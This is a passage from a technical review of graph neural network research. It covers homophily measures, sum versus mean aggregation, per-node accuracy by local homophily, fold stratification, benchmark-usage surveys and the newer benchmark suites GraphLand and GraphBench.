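| 0.1 | 1.00 | **2.45** | 2.02 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | **1.30** |
| 0.5 | **1.00** | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| 0.7 | **1.00** | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | **2.45** | 0.26 |

Averaging neighbours' features works best when homophily is very high or very low, and loses all the information in the middle of the scale. Luan and colleagues call this the mid-homophily pitfall. At a homophily of 0.7, most edges join nodes of the same class, yet a node's own features separate the classes better than its neighbours' average does. With more classes, the worst point occurs at a lower homophily, as their five-class experiments showed.

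They then tested the idea on nine real datasets. They trained a GCN and SGC, each with and without averaging, and counted the nodes that were significantly closer to their own class than to others. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the model with more such nodes was also more accurate. The exception was the GCN on Pubmed.

This requires trained models, so the paper also proposes a faster test. It samples 500 labelled nodes and runs a simple classifier first on their own features and then on their neighbourhood averages. After 100 repetitions, a statistical test shows which input gives better accuracy. This method correctly predicted whether averaging would help in 17 of the 18 cases, whereas every homophily measure, with a cut-off at 0.5, was wrong in at least five.

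The new test's advantage over node homophily depends on two doubtful datasets. Node homophily made five errors, four of them on the original Chameleon and Squirrel, where duplicates make averaging look especially useful. On the other seven datasets, both measures made one error in 14 cases. In principle the new test should still be better, because it could detect a case like Minesweeper. But it amounts to a small-scale comparison of SGC with a feature-only classifier, and running the real models may be almost as easy.

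Zheng and colleagues instead combined three properties in one formula: how often linked nodes share a class, how similar the neighbours of same-class nodes are, and how far a node's features depend on those of its neighbours. They model the last of these as

$$X = \left(I - \frac{h_F}{\rho(A)}\,A\right)^{-1} X(0)$$

where $X(0)$ holds hidden features that depend only on the class, and $\rho(A)$ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix. A positive $h_F$ pulls the features of linked nodes together, a negative one pushes them apart, and at zero they don't affect each other. On 31 real datasets, the combined measure correlated with GNN performance much better than 17 existing measures. The estimate of $h_F$ assumes that the hidden features of same-class nodes are similar, which may not be true of every dataset.

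### Sum or mean

A measure might also help in choosing a model's design. In June 2026, Sharma and Sharma tested this for one decision, whether a GNN should add up or average the vectors of a node's neighbours. A sum reflects the number of neighbours, so someone with 6 women among 10 friends and someone with 60 among 100 have the same average but different sums.

One experiment compared sum and mean aggregation in GIN, a model designed to tell graph structures apart, on 24 datasets, keeping everything else the same. The rank correlation between edge homophily and the sum's lead over the mean was only 0.46, although a common rule of thumb recommends the sum for homophilous graphs and the mean for others.

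Label informativeness did much better on 16 of the datasets, with a correlation of 0.885. A simple cut-off, fitted each time to the other 15 datasets, predicted the winner on 14 of the 16. Across all 24 datasets, however, the correlation was 0.51, hardly better than for edge homophily. Some or all versions had failed to learn on three of the eight datasets excluded from the 16. The other five were Facebook friendship networks from American universities, and these account for most of the drop.

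| Dataset | Label informativeness | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | 0.00 | 72.4 | 82.9 |
| Tolokers | 0.01 | 69.4 | 75.6 |
| Pubmed | 0.41 | 77.4 | 75.8 |
| Cora | 0.59 | 75.5 | 68.6 |
| Amazon-Photo | 0.67 | 89.9 | 33.3 |
| Penn94 (Facebook) | 0.00 | 80.7 | 73.6 |
| Amherst41 (Facebook) | 0.00 | 77.5 | 68.3 |
| JohnsHopkins55 (Facebook) | 0.01 | 78.3 | 67.9 |

The class in the Facebook graphs is gender, and one friend's gender is almost no help in predicting a user's own. The cut-off therefore predicts that the mean will win, but the sum won on all five graphs, by 5 to 10 points.

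When Sharma and Sharma replaced the users' features with random noise on three of the graphs, the sum's lead grew, so the lead must come from the network itself. A large number of friends doesn't explain the lead on its own, since random graphs with similar numbers of links showed no consistent advantage for the sum.

The best remaining clue is the spectral gap, the graph's second-lowest frequency in the sense used for smoothing. It is low in graphs with bottlenecks between groups and high in well-mixed ones, where repeated averaging quickly makes all nodes alike. It was between 0.078 and 0.178 in the Facebook graphs and at most 0.067 in the other datasets with very low informativeness. But Sharma and Sharma picked it as the best of five candidates after seeing the results, and the gap for Tolokers, where the mean does better, is just below the Facebook range. In a separate test using models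 with two or more layers, the sum's lead shrank or reversed on three of four Facebook graphs. This is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, which also used two layers.

The correlations of 0.885 and 0.46 aren't directly comparable, because the first covers 16 datasets and the second, for edge homophily, covers all 24. On the same 16, the published scores give edge homophily a correlation of about 0.67. Sharma and Sharma didn't test adjusted homophily, but 11 of the 16 datasets have published values for it. On those 11, its correlation is roughly 0.8, against 0.9 for informativeness. Much of the improvement over edge homophily may therefore come from correcting for chance, which adjusted homophily also does.

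The largest gaps between the sum and mean versions partly reflect failed training. The mean version scored 33.3% on Amazon-Photo, where feature-only models can exceed 90%. With batch normalisation, which keeps the values inside the network on a similar scale, the sum version's lead fell from 57 points to 14 on Amazon-Photo and from 52 to 2 on Coauthor-CS. On the Facebook graph Amherst41, normalisation increased the lead from 9 points to 30, but only because the mean version fell to chance accuracy in every run.

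The rule is also weaker for other models. On the same 16 datasets, the correlation was 0.57 when Sharma and Sharma compared sum and mean versions of the GCN. With GraphSAGE it was 0.32, too low to distinguish from chance.

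## How accuracy varies between nodes of the same graph

Pubmed is a homophilous graph, but about one in six of its papers has mostly neighbours from other classes. Because these papers are a minority, a GNN can misclassify many of them and still have high overall accuracy. Detecting this requires breaking accuracy down by local homophily, the fraction of a node's neighbours that share its class.

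### Local homophily within one graph

Node homophily is the average of local homophily over all nodes, so it hides how much the values vary. Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Disentangling Homophily and Rarity*, give the share of nodes at each level for five datasets:

| Dataset | Below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pubmed | 13.7% | 2.7% | 9.6% | 74.1% |
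| ogbn-arxiv | 17.9% | 12.1% | 21.1% | 48.9% |
| Amazon-Ratings | 38.6% | 27.1% | 22.2% | 12.0% |
| arXiv-year | 56.1% | 19.6% | 11.4% | 12.9% |
| Roman-Empire | 89.6% | 6.0% | 4.1% | 0.4% |

Most papers in Pubmed have neighbours almost entirely from their own class, and most of the rest have neighbours almost entirely from other classes.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose a test set has 1,000 papers, and 840 of them have neighbours mostly of their own class, roughly as in Pubmed. Model A relies heavily on the neighbours, and model B relies more on each paper's own words.

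| | 840 papers with mostly same-class neighbours | 160 other papers | All 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 798 right (95%) | 32 right (20%) | 830 right (83%) |
| Model B | 714 right (85%) | 116 right (72.5%) | 830 right (83%) |

The models would have equal accuracy in a results table. But if the task were to find fraudulent accounts that link mostly to honest ones, model A would miss most of the fraudulent accounts.

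The difference in group size also means that a new model can raise the average accuracy while getting considerably worse on the 160 papers in the small group. A gain of one point on the large group cancels out a loss of more than five points on the small one.

### GCN and MLP on majority and minority nodes

*Demystifying Structural Disparity in Graph Neural Networks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar contrast between real models. It uses "majority nodes" for nodes that follow a graph's prevailing pattern and "minority nodes" for the others. In a homophilous graph, the minority nodes are those with low local homophily.

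One study grouped nodes by local homophily and compared a GCN with an ordinary MLP and with GLNN, an MLP trained to imitate a GNN's predictions. GLNN is useful here because an ordinary MLP can be so much weaker overall that comparing it with the GCN by group reveals little. On Pubmed and ogbn-arxiv, both MLPs beat the GCN on nodes with a local homophily below 0.4, and the GCN beat them on homophilous nodes. On Chameleon and Squirrel, where homophilous nodes are the minority, the MLPs often beat the GCN on those nodes, but the ordinary MLP lost to the GCN in every group on Chameleon.

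To explain the pattern, Mao and colleagues use a model with two classes whose features have the means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. For a node of class 1 with local homophily $h$, the average over its neighbours has the expected value

$$h\mu_1 + (1-h)\mu_2$$

Two groups of nodes in the same class start with the same feature distribution. If their local homophily is $h_1$ and $h_2$, averaging their neighbours' features moves the groups' centres apart by $|h_1 - h_2|$ times the distance between the class means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. Suppose most nodes have a local homophily of 0.9 and a few have 0.1. A minority node of class 1 then has an expected average of $0.1\mu_1 + 0.9\mu_2$, the same as a typical node of class 2. A classifier that uses only these averages and is trained mostly on typical nodes will put it in class 2.

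They also derived an upper limit on a GNN's error for a group of test nodes. The limit grows with the distance between the group's averaged features and those of the training nodes, and with the difference in local homophily between the two sets. A growing upper limit doesn't prove that the error itself grows, so they tested this on the same four datasets. They matched each test node with the closest training node, added up the two differences, and sorted the test nodes into five equal groups by the total. The accuracy of five GNNs fell as the total rose. When they sorted by the difference in local homophily alone, accuracy showed no clear trend among the three groups with the smallest differences.

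Deeper GNNs gained accuracy mostly on minority nodes and lost a little on majority nodes. One likely reason is that minority and training nodes differ less in their share of same-class neighbors when the count includes nodes several steps away.

In a harsher test, models were trained only on majority nodes and tested only on minority nodes. The first row gives the GCN's accuracy on a random split of the same size.

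| Model and split | Pubmed | ogbn-arxiv | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, random split | 89.2 | 73.0 | 58.1 | 75.1 |
| GCN, minority test nodes | 51.0 | 34.9 | 32.1 | 43.4 |
| MLP, minority test nodes | 68.4 | 33.2 | 24.6 | 34.8 |
| GCNII, minority test nodes | 67.8 | 36.8 | 37.2 | 41.3 |

The GCN loses 38 points on Pubmed and falls 17 points behind the MLP, but the MLP does badly on these papers too. It scores about 19 points below the 87.8% that an MLP reached on ordinary Pubmed splits in Ma and colleagues' experiments. The splits differ, but a gap this large suggests that the papers are hard to classify partly because of their own words. A paper that mostly cites work on another topic may also use that topic's vocabulary.

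The high GCN scores in the first row suggest that Squirrel and Chameleon are the original versions, in which duplicates leak labels. The results on Pubmed and ogbn-arxiv are therefore better evidence.

### When a node departs from the training graph

Loveland, Heimann and colleagues (2023), in *On Performance Discrepancies Across Local Homophily Levels in Graph Neural Networks*, worked out how the prediction for one node changes with its local homophily. Their model is a GNN with a single linear layer that adds each node's features to those of its neighbours. There are two classes, and every training node has $d$ neighbours and a local homophily of $h$. For a test node of the first class with local homophily $h + \alpha$, the scores for the two classes are

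$$z = (1,\ 0) + b\,(\alpha,\ -\alpha), \qquad b = \frac{d}{1 + d(2h-1)}$$

The model picks the class with the higher score. If $\alpha$ is zero, the correct class scores 1 and the other scores 0. With four neighbours and $h = 0.8$, $b$ is 1.18. A test node with two neighbours of its own class has $\alpha = -0.3$ and scores of 0.65 and 0.35, so the prediction is still correct. With only one neighbour of its own class, the scores are 0.35 and 0.65, and the prediction is wrong.

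Setting the two scores equal gives the local homophily at which the prediction changes:

$$h_t = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2d}$$

This formula does not contain the training graph's homophily, $h$, which determines only the sign of $b$ and therefore which side of the cut-off the model gets right. If $h$ is above the cut-off, the model learns to choose the majority class among a node and its neighbours, and it fails on nodes below the cut-off. It learns the reverse rule if $h$ is below the cut-off, and then fails on nodes above it. For example, in a graph with $h = 0.2$ and four neighbours per node, the model mislabels a node that has two neighbours of its own class.

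A node's homophily can differ from the training graph's without making the prediction worse. At $h = 0.8$, a node whose neighbours all share its class gets an even higher score for the correct class than a typical node does.

The second theorem in the paper covers a GNN that keeps a node's own features separate, as GraphSAGE and H2GCN do. The scores have the same form, with a different coefficient:

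$$b' = \frac{d^2(2h-1)}{1 + d^2(2h-1)^2}$$

Loveland and colleagues conclude that this design is generally less sensitive to local homophily. The formulas support this for heterophilous graphs. With four neighbours and $h = 0.2$, the coefficient shrinks in magnitude from −2.86 to −1.42, and the node with two matching neighbours now gets the right label. But at $h = 0.8$ the coefficient grows from 1.18 to 1.42, so keeping the features separate does not reduce sensitivity there. The theorems also assume that a node's own features reveal its class without noise, in which case a trained MLP would never make a mistake.

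Experiments on synthetic graphs give the separate design more support. On graphs with an edge homophily of 0.1 or 0.9, models designed for heterophily had F1 scores up to 0.5 higher than the GCN and GAT on nodes whose local homophily was far from the graph's overall level. The gaps between groups shrank when the graphs contained more nodes at every level of local homophily.

On Cora and Coauthor-CS, the GNNs' F1 advantage over an MLP fell by almost 0.6 from the most homophilous nodes to the least, and the MLP beat every GNN on the heterophilous nodes. On Wisconsin and Squirrel, the MLP was ahead almost everywhere, and the difference in F1 shifted by 0.2 to 0.4 in its favour as local homophily rose.

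### Low homophily or rarity

In Pubmed, nodes with low local homophily are also rare, so poor accuracy on them has two possible explanations. Neighbours from other classes might make a node hard to classify in any graph, or the model might have seen too few such nodes in training. Ness and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in a preregistered study in August 2026.

The study trains six GNNs and an MLP on two homophilous and three heterophilous datasets, with 30 runs for each combination of model and dataset. In the heterophilous graphs, the rare nodes are those with high local homophily. If rarity makes nodes hard to classify, these nodes should be hard too.

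For each run, they subtracted the macro F1 score on the rare nodes from the score on the whole test set. Because rare nodes might belong to harder classes, they reweighted the rare nodes to give each class the same share as in the whole test set. The table shows the adjusted gaps, in points, for four of the models. A positive gap means the model did worse on the rare nodes.

| Dataset | Rare nodes | MLP | GCN | GraphSAGE | H2GCN |
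|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pubmed | low homophily | 19.7 | 36.4 | 35.0 | 29.8 |
| ogbn-arxiv | low homophily | 10.6 | 35.0 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Roman-Empire | high homophily | −2.2 | −9.6 | 10.6 | 3.0 |
| Amazon-Ratings | high homophily | −18.5 | −50.9 | −32.4 | −28.5 |
| arXiv-year | high homophily | 1.5 | 6.1 | 0.1 | 2.5 |

Every model did much worse on the rare nodes of the two homophilous graphs but much better on those of Amazon-Ratings, where the GCN's gap was 51 points. The gaps on arXiv-year are small, and on Roman-Empire some models did better on the rare nodes and others did worse. Rarity alone can't explain these results, because the direction of the gap varies between graphs.

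These papers are hard to classify even for the MLP, which ignores the edges and has a gap of almost 20 points on Pubmed. The GCN's gap there is 17 points larger. H2GCN has a smaller gap than the GCN on both homophilous graphs, but the heterophily-specific models show no consistent advantage on the other three graphs.

Ness and colleagues also rewired the edges of rare nodes without retraining the models. Each change moved a node's local homophily towards the graph's average without changing any node's number of neighbours. As a control, they made the same number of changes without altering local homophily. On Pubmed and ogbn-arxiv, where the rewiring raised local homophily, the models scored higher on the rare nodes than with the control. On arXiv-year, where the rewiring lowered local homophily, they scored lower than with the control, even though the nodes had become more typical of the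 graph.

They conclude that low local homophily makes nodes harder to classify whether or not such nodes are rare, and that the earlier claim about homophilous nodes in heterophilous graphs lacks clear support. This is a convincing argument against rarity as a general explanation, but a weaker objection to Loveland and colleagues' theory, which predicts that homophilous nodes will be harder to classify only if a model has learned the reverse rule. Amazon-Ratings counts as heterophilous in this study because its average local homophily is below 0.5. But its adjusted homophily is 0.14, so a neighbour is still more likely than chance to share a product's class, and a GNN would not be expected to learn the reverse rule. Roman-Empire is a better test because its adjusted homophily is negative, but the GCN and GraphSAGE give conflicting results on it.

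Ness and colleagues also tested whether averaging destroys the information needed to classify the rare nodes. They froze the trained GNNs and retrained only the layers after message passing, giving more weight to groups of nodes with high error. On Pubmed, this raised the GCN's macro F1 on the rare nodes from 51.2 to 62.0, while retraining the whole model raised it to 63.4. Most of the information was therefore still there, but the original classifier had not used it. For ACM-GCN, the same procedure achieved less than a fifth of the gain from full retraining.

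Better scores on the rare nodes often came with worse scores on the others. This suggests that the mix of training nodes matters to some extent, because a classifier fitted mostly to typical nodes tends to score better on them and worse on rare ones.

### Folds with the same mix of nodes

If accuracy depends on local homophily, a random test set with more homophilous nodes will give a higher score. *Not All Nodes Are Created Equal* (September 2026) measured this with 200 random test sets for each of nine combinations of model and dataset. The test set's average local homophily explained 29% of the variance in accuracy for one GNN on Cora, but only 2% for another on Actor. Local homophily was a statistically significant factor in all nine cases, though most of the variation had other causes.

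The paper proposes a method called HpStrat, which divides the nodes into equal parts, or folds, with a similar mix of local homophily:

1. Calculate every node's local homophily from the true labels.
2. Sort the nodes into ten bins of equal width, from 0–0.1 to 0.9–1.
3. Within each bin, group the nodes by class and shuffle each group.
4. Deal out each group one node at a time, like cards, starting with the fold that has the fewest nodes so far.

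Suppose the first bin contains ten nodes of class A and six of class B, and there are four folds. Dealing out class A gives the folds 3, 3, 2 and 2 nodes. Dealing out class B then starts with the third fold, so each fold ends up with four nodes. The experiments used each fold once as the test set, with another for validation and the remaining two for training.

The paper compares HpStrat with random folds and with folds balanced only by class, using 15 datasets and seven GNNs. For each combination of dataset and model, it ranks the three methods by how much test accuracy varied between folds, with rank 1 for the least variation. HpStrat had a mean rank of 1.49, compared with 2.20 for class-balanced folds and 2.31 for random ones. It ranked best on 13 of the 15 datasets.

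Wisconsin and Actor were the exceptions. Most of their nodes have a local homophily close to zero and fall into the lowest bins, so HpStrat does little more than balance by class. This can't be the whole explanation, since HpStrat ranked first on Texas and Roman-Empire, where local homophily is even lower on average.

Ranks also don't show how small the improvement is. HpStrat reduced the standard deviation between folds by an average of 0.53 points compared with random folds. In a repeat of the experiment with six random seeds, the average reduction was 0.26 points, and the reduction on Cora fell from 1.21 to 0.44 points.

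The model with the highest mean accuracy differed between the three methods on 8 of the 15 datasets. This shows that the models have similar accuracy, but not that HpStrat leads to the right choice, since the top model could also differ between two sets of random folds.

A steadier score is not necessarily more valid. With HpStrat, the GCN scored 27.1% on Amazon-Ratings with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, but always guessing the largest class would give about 37%, and Luo and colleagues' tuned GCN scored 53.8%. The folds gave a precise measurement of a badly configured model. Model A from the earlier example would also get a steady 83% if every fold had the same share of difficult papers, while still misclassifying four out of five of the difficult ones.

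HpStrat is designed to remove one source of variation, so its standard deviation is of little use for predicting how a model would do on nodes with a different mix of local homophily. New accounts in a social network, for instance, may have different kinds of links from established ones.

### What to report besides the average

A results table should give accuracy for several ranges of local homophily, with the number of test nodes in each, because some ranges can contain too few nodes for a precise estimate. A random test set of 1,000 Pubmed papers would have about 137 with a local homophily below 0.25, and an accuracy of 50% on them would have a standard error of 4.3 points. Only about 27 papers would fall between 0.25 and 0.5, and the standard error at the same accuracy would be almost 10 points. Larger test sets or wider ranges would reduce these errors.

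The table should also include a well-tuned MLP for every range. Without one, a reader of the Pubmed results might attribute the GCN's entire gap on low-homophily papers to message passing, even though the MLP's gap is more than half as large. Macro F1 or accuracy by class would show whether a group is hard mainly because of the classes in it.

This breakdown requires the true labels, so it can be part of an evaluation but can't be used to identify unreliable predictions on unlabeled nodes. A model's uncertainty can be computed without labels, but it seems to be a poor substitute where homophily is low. In *Diagnosing GNN Failure Modes with Layer-Wise Probe Entropy*, Bao, Gonzàlez I Català and Liò (2026) trained a simple classifier on the output of each layer of a GNN and measured how the classifiers' uncertainty about a node correlated with their error on it across layers. For a four-layer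 GCN, the average correlation was 0.63 on eight homophilous datasets and 0.13 on four heterophilous ones.

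## Which datasets researchers use and what could replace them

Researchers have known since 2023 that Chameleon and Squirrel leak test labels and that the university web graphs are too small for reliable rankings. Use of these old low-homophily datasets is still growing. In 2025, 42.4% of the conference papers that used any of five common groups of graph benchmarks included at least one of these datasets. Newer collections with industrial data or computer-generated graphs could replace them, but none fixes all of the problems.

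### A survey of 885 papers

The 42.4% comes from Ritzert's collection of published scores, which on 15 October 2026 held 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers. One language model judged from the title and abstract whether a paper was about graph learning. Another matched tables in the paper's source files to datasets and copied the scores and method names.

The old low-homophily datasets were the second most used of the five groups. The share of papers using an older collection of small graphs for whole-graph classification fell over the same period. Each share is calculated only among papers that use at least one of the five groups, so the share among all graph-learning papers is lower.

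In 57.3% of the papers that report results on Cornell, the best known MLP score is higher than every non-MLP result. Texas, Wisconsin, Actor, Pubmed and the co-authorship graphs show the same pattern. Ritzert compares each paper's results with the best MLP score in the whole collection, whatever its date, so the models in these papers didn't necessarily lose to an MLP in the same table. The best MLP score on Cornell is also probably partly luck, because it is the highest of many published scores and each split has only 37 test pages.

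Among datasets with at least five papers, message-passing GNNs lead on 47.2% and graph transformers on 39.1%, with ties divided equally. On node-level tasks, the shares are 52.8% and 30.0%.

### Outdated baselines

In 67.1% of the papers Ritzert could check, at least one result was significantly worse than a value already published for the same method. That figure is high partly because papers contain 31 results on average. The test uses a 5% significance level without correcting for multiple comparisons, so an equally good earlier result would look significantly better 2.5% of the time. With 31 independent comparisons, a paper would have a 54% chance of at least one false positive.

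The share of individual results is better evidence. Of all comparable results, 16.8% were significantly worse than an earlier value, far more than 2.5%. This share may still be somewhat too high, because a result can be compared with several earlier values, and because any difference counts as significant when neither paper gives a standard deviation.

To see how much these gaps matter, Ritzert calculated how far the better value would move a method towards the best known score on the dataset:

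$$\frac{|\text{value in the paper} - \text{better value}|}{|\text{value in the paper} - \text{best score of any method}|}$$

Suppose a paper lists a GCN at 80%, another paper reports 84% for a GCN, and the best method scores 86%. The better GCN value closes four of the six points between the listed GCN and the best method, or 67% of the gap. In 38.5% of the cases, the better value closed at least half of the gap. The share was 26.2% for citation datasets and 75.0% for a group of benchmarks meant to test long-range dependencies. Outdated values were less common on the Open Graph Benchmark, which has a public leaderboard where authors can look up current scores.

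Methods with the same base name count as one method, so "GCN" and "GCN (tuned)" share an entry. On Roman-Empire, the tuned GCN with residual connections would therefore make the 2023 GCN score outdated, although it is debatable whether the tuned version is a better-tuned baseline or a different model.

Results from different protocols can also end up in the same list. A correct GCN score on Pubmed with 60 training labels would look outdated next to one obtained with many more. Ritzert uses rules to exclude incompatible results but acknowledges that some may get through. In a check on ten papers, 99.2% of the extracted results were correct, but the pipeline found only 63.9% of the results it should have, so it probably misses some outdated baselines. The collection also covers only papers on the preprint server arXiv, which has about 80% of the papers from three major machine-learning conferences.

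### Why old datasets stay in use

Papers from 2026 suggest that old datasets stay in use partly because authors reuse earlier lists of datasets. *Can Graph Foundation Models Generalize Over Architecture?* (2026) uses 30 datasets, including all six of the old low-homophily graphs, and takes most of them from a 2025 paper. It leaves out ogbn-arxiv because the graph was too large to work with, and two social networks because their download links no longer worked. This kind of selection favors small graphs that are still easy to download.

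Researchers often use new datasets alongside the old ones instead of replacing them. *Not Just Oversmoothing* (2026) uses all five rebuilt low-homophily datasets along with the older Cornell, Texas, Wisconsin and Actor. *The Universal Classifier for Graph Learning* (2026) leaves out Chameleon and Squirrel because of the duplicates and adds data from two of the newer collections, GraphLand and GraphBench.

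### The 2025 position paper

*Position*, by Maya Bechler-Speicher and eleven co-authors, argues that graph learning will lose relevance unless its benchmarks improve. The paper makes four complaints:

- Few benchmarks represent applications where machine learning on graphs could make a large difference, such as chip design or relational databases.
- Many datasets are graphs only because someone chose to represent the data that way, and the edges may not help with the task.
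- Researchers compare new models with weak baselines on small datasets and make too much of minor gains.
- As a result, the field has no true foundation model, one that works across many kinds of graph.

To test the second complaint, the authors replaced the chemical bonds in three molecular datasets with a fixed, regular pattern of edges unrelated to chemistry. In five of nine comparisons, the model with the artificial edges did as well as the original or better. The evidence is weak, since each score averages only three runs and some standard deviations exceed 4 points. The tasks also involve whole graphs rather than node classification. The paper suggests that text might predict an article's category better than citations do, but on Cora with few labels, the GCN scores 26 points higher than an MLP, which ignores citations.

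The experiment on baselines is more relevant to node classification. In the 2023 comparison on the rebuilt datasets, the standard GNNs had extra components that the heterophily-specific models lacked. *Position* removed the two-layer MLPs after message passing and the linear input and output layers from the standard GNNs, and used a simpler nonlinear function. The last row shows the best heterophily-specific model from 2023.

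| Model | Roman-Empire, without → with | Amazon-Ratings, without → with | Minesweeper, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 44.4 → 73.7 | 44.3 → 48.7 | 72.9 → 89.8 |
| GraphSAGE | 80.8 → 85.7 | 43.4 → 53.6 | 83.8 → 93.5 |
| GAT | 51.1 → 80.9 | 44.5 → 49.1 | 74.4 → 92.0 |
| Best heterophily-specific model | 79.9 | 52.7 | 90.9 |

The three standard models beat the best heterophily-specific model in five of nine comparisons when they have the extra components, but in only one when they don't. The table probably overstates the effect of these components, because the stripped models kept the 2023 settings, which may not suit them. But it is good evidence that the 2023 ranking depended heavily on the additions. *Position* recommends rules for using the datasets, such as a limit on model size and a list of permitted changes to the architecture. It doesn't reject the datasets themselves.

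It also proposes competitions with hidden test sets and baselines that use only the node features. It recommends testing one model on many datasets instead of training a separate model for each.

### Responses to the position paper

The published disagreement is mostly about emphasis and remedies. Frasca, Graziani and colleagues, in *Community Takes on the Future of Graph Learning*, summarize a discussion among about 50 researchers in February 2025. They are more hopeful about the field, citing the use of GNNs in traffic prediction, recommendation systems and the search for antibiotics. But many participants wanted to move away from artificial benchmarks. Several of the position paper's authors took part, so the discussion is not an independent reply. Success in applications doesn't answer the complaint about benchmarks, since a method can be useful even if the usual tests are poor at ranking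 its variants.

Other researchers have built on the criticism. In *No Metric to Rule Them All*, Coupette, Wayland and colleagues (2025) ask how to evaluate the quality of datasets. In *Do Graph Neural Networks Improve Node Representation Learning for All?*, Dong, Shiao and colleagues (2025) argue that common benchmarks hide weaknesses of GNNs that older methods for representing nodes mostly don't share.

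In *Have Graph — Will Lift?*, Rieck (2026) also raises a concern about who maintains the data. Rieck found that six of the download addresses in PyTorch Geometric, a widely used library for graph learning, pointed to a website that no longer existed and another six pointed to Dropbox. Rieck wants new datasets to have version control, a maintenance plan and a record of who collected the data and why. Version control would have helped with the Cornell dataset, for which papers report three different values of edge homophily.

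### GraphLand

*GraphLand* (Bazhenov, Platonov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) contains 14 datasets from industrial applications, with between 11,800 and 2.9 million nodes. They include networks of websites, roads, shop products and social media users. Seven are classification tasks and seven are regression tasks, where the model predicts a number, such as the average speed on a stretch of road. The datasets use ten different graphs, since some graphs are used for more than one task. Many node features are numbers and categories, such as a product's colour, instead of the word counts common in older datasets.

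The unbiased homophily of the classification datasets ranges from 0.10 to 0.98:

| Dataset | What to predict | Classes | Unbiased homophily |
|---|---|---|---|
| pokec-regions | user's region | 183 | 0.98 |
| city-reviews | whether a user posts fake reviews | 2 | 0.69 |
| web-topics | website's topic | 28 | 0.55 |
| hm-categories | product category | 21 | 0.38 |
| web-fraud | whether a website is fraudulent | 2 | 0.32 |
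| artnet-exp | whether a user makes explicit art | 2 | 0.28 |
| tolokers-2 | whether a worker was banned | 2 | 0.10 |

If the 183 regions were the same size and the friendships between regions were evenly spread, an unbiased homophily of 0.98 would require only 35% of friendships to be within a region. Bazhenov and colleagues call all but the first two datasets non-homophilous, though web-topics only loosely fits that label. All seven values are positive, so none of these graphs clearly tends to link different classes, unlike Roman-Empire, whose value is −0.49.

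#### Boosted trees

Companies often use gradient-boosted decision trees for this kind of data. The method builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. Bazhenov and colleagues gave the trees information about the graph by adding the mean, maximum and minimum of each feature over a node's neighbours.

When trained on 10% of nodes, these trees had the highest average score on five of the 11 datasets they finished within 24 hours. Bazhenov and colleagues count four, perhaps because they treat one as a tie. On the two road networks, the trees scored almost 2 points higher than the best GNN. On all five datasets, the GNNs beat a neural network given the same neighbour columns, so the trees probably did well because they handle numerical features well. But on pokec-regions, the trees scored 9.5% and the best GNN scored 46.5%.

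GraphLand's comparison doesn't include label propagation, which would be a natural baseline for pokec-regions. The average user has 27 neighbours, so with 10% of nodes labelled, nearly three of those neighbours would have a known region.

#### Splits by time

Many GraphLand datasets have a split in which the training nodes are older than the test nodes. A stricter version also removes the test nodes and their edges from the graph during training. The table compares both versions with a random split of the same size. It shows accuracy for the first two datasets and average precision, which measures how well a model finds members of the rarer class, for the others.

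| Dataset | Model | Random | By time | By time, test nodes unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hm-categories | GAT | 79.2 | 61.3 | 59.3 |
| | Boosted trees | 67.1 | 52.5 | 47.5 |
| pokec-regions | GAT | 46.7 | 20.4 | 13.4 |
| | Boosted trees | 12.2 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| artnet-exp | GAT | 50.6 | 41.9 | 41.6 |
| | Boosted trees | 49.3 | 39.9 | 39.9 |
| tolokers-2 | GAT | 63.8 | 38.6 | 24.5 |
| | Boosted trees | 62.2 | 31.8 | 45.5 |

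The drops on hm-categories and pokec-regions are large. Part of the drop on tolokers-2 occurs because the share of banned workers is 21.8% in the random test set but 8.6% among the newer workers. A model that guesses at random gets an average precision equal to that share.

The split can also change which model is best. On tolokers-2, GAT had the highest score with the random split, the GCN with the split by time (46.7), and the boosted trees when the test nodes were unseen. In that last setting, GAT scored 21 points below the trees, which is a large gap even though GAT's standard deviation was almost 10 points. Researchers can't observe this kind of reversal on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed with their random splits.

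#### Remaining problems

Eight of GraphLand's 14 datasets come from one technology company's services, so the collection is less varied than its range of subjects suggests. Bazhenov and colleagues also selected graphs whose edges help with the task, which makes GraphLand, like the rebuilt low-homophily datasets, a poor test of models meant to cope with unhelpful edges. Because its graphs are fixed, researchers could gradually overfit to them, as they may have done with Cora.

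GraphLand found that foundation models for graphs performed poorly, but in the 2026 comparison by Platonov and colleagues, GraphPFN came first on all ten datasets after further training on each graph. Six older foundation models still lost to every tuned GNN. On hm-categories, four of them scored below 19.5%, the accuracy of always guessing the most common category. GraphLand, GraphPFN and the 2026 comparison share some authors, so an independent replication would be valuable.

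### GraphBench

*GraphBench* (Stoll, Qian and colleagues, 2025) offers 38 datasets from fields such as social networks, chip design, weather forecasting and combinatorial optimization. Ten of the position paper's twelve authors worked on it, and it puts several of their proposals into practice. Each dataset has fixed splits and its own metric, and the software includes scripts for tuning models in the same way. The baselines include two models that ignore the edges, one of them an MLP. Some test sets differ systematically from the training data, for example because they come from a later period.

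The social network data come from Bluesky. Nodes are users, and a directed edge means one user quoted, replied to or reposted another. A model must use the posts and interactions up to a certain date to predict the typical number of likes, replies and reposts that a user's later posts will receive. The test graph is denser than the training graph because it contains all earlier interactions as well as newer ones.

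On the graph of quotes, the rank correlation between predicted and actual likes was 0.31 for the MLP and 0.38 for GIN+, a strengthened version of GIN. The edges therefore seem to help, but even the best model explained only about 17% of the variance in likes. Stoll and colleagues consider GraphLand's social networks less realistic because most have limited information about users and undirected friendships that don't change over time.

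Shared tuning scripts address weak baselines more directly than new data can. But they work only if researchers run them for every model, including the older ones, and don't copy scores from earlier papers. GraphBench is not a direct replacement for Cora. Its Bluesky task is regression, so it has no classes from which to calculate homophily, and most of the suite's subjects have little to do with classifying papers, products or users.

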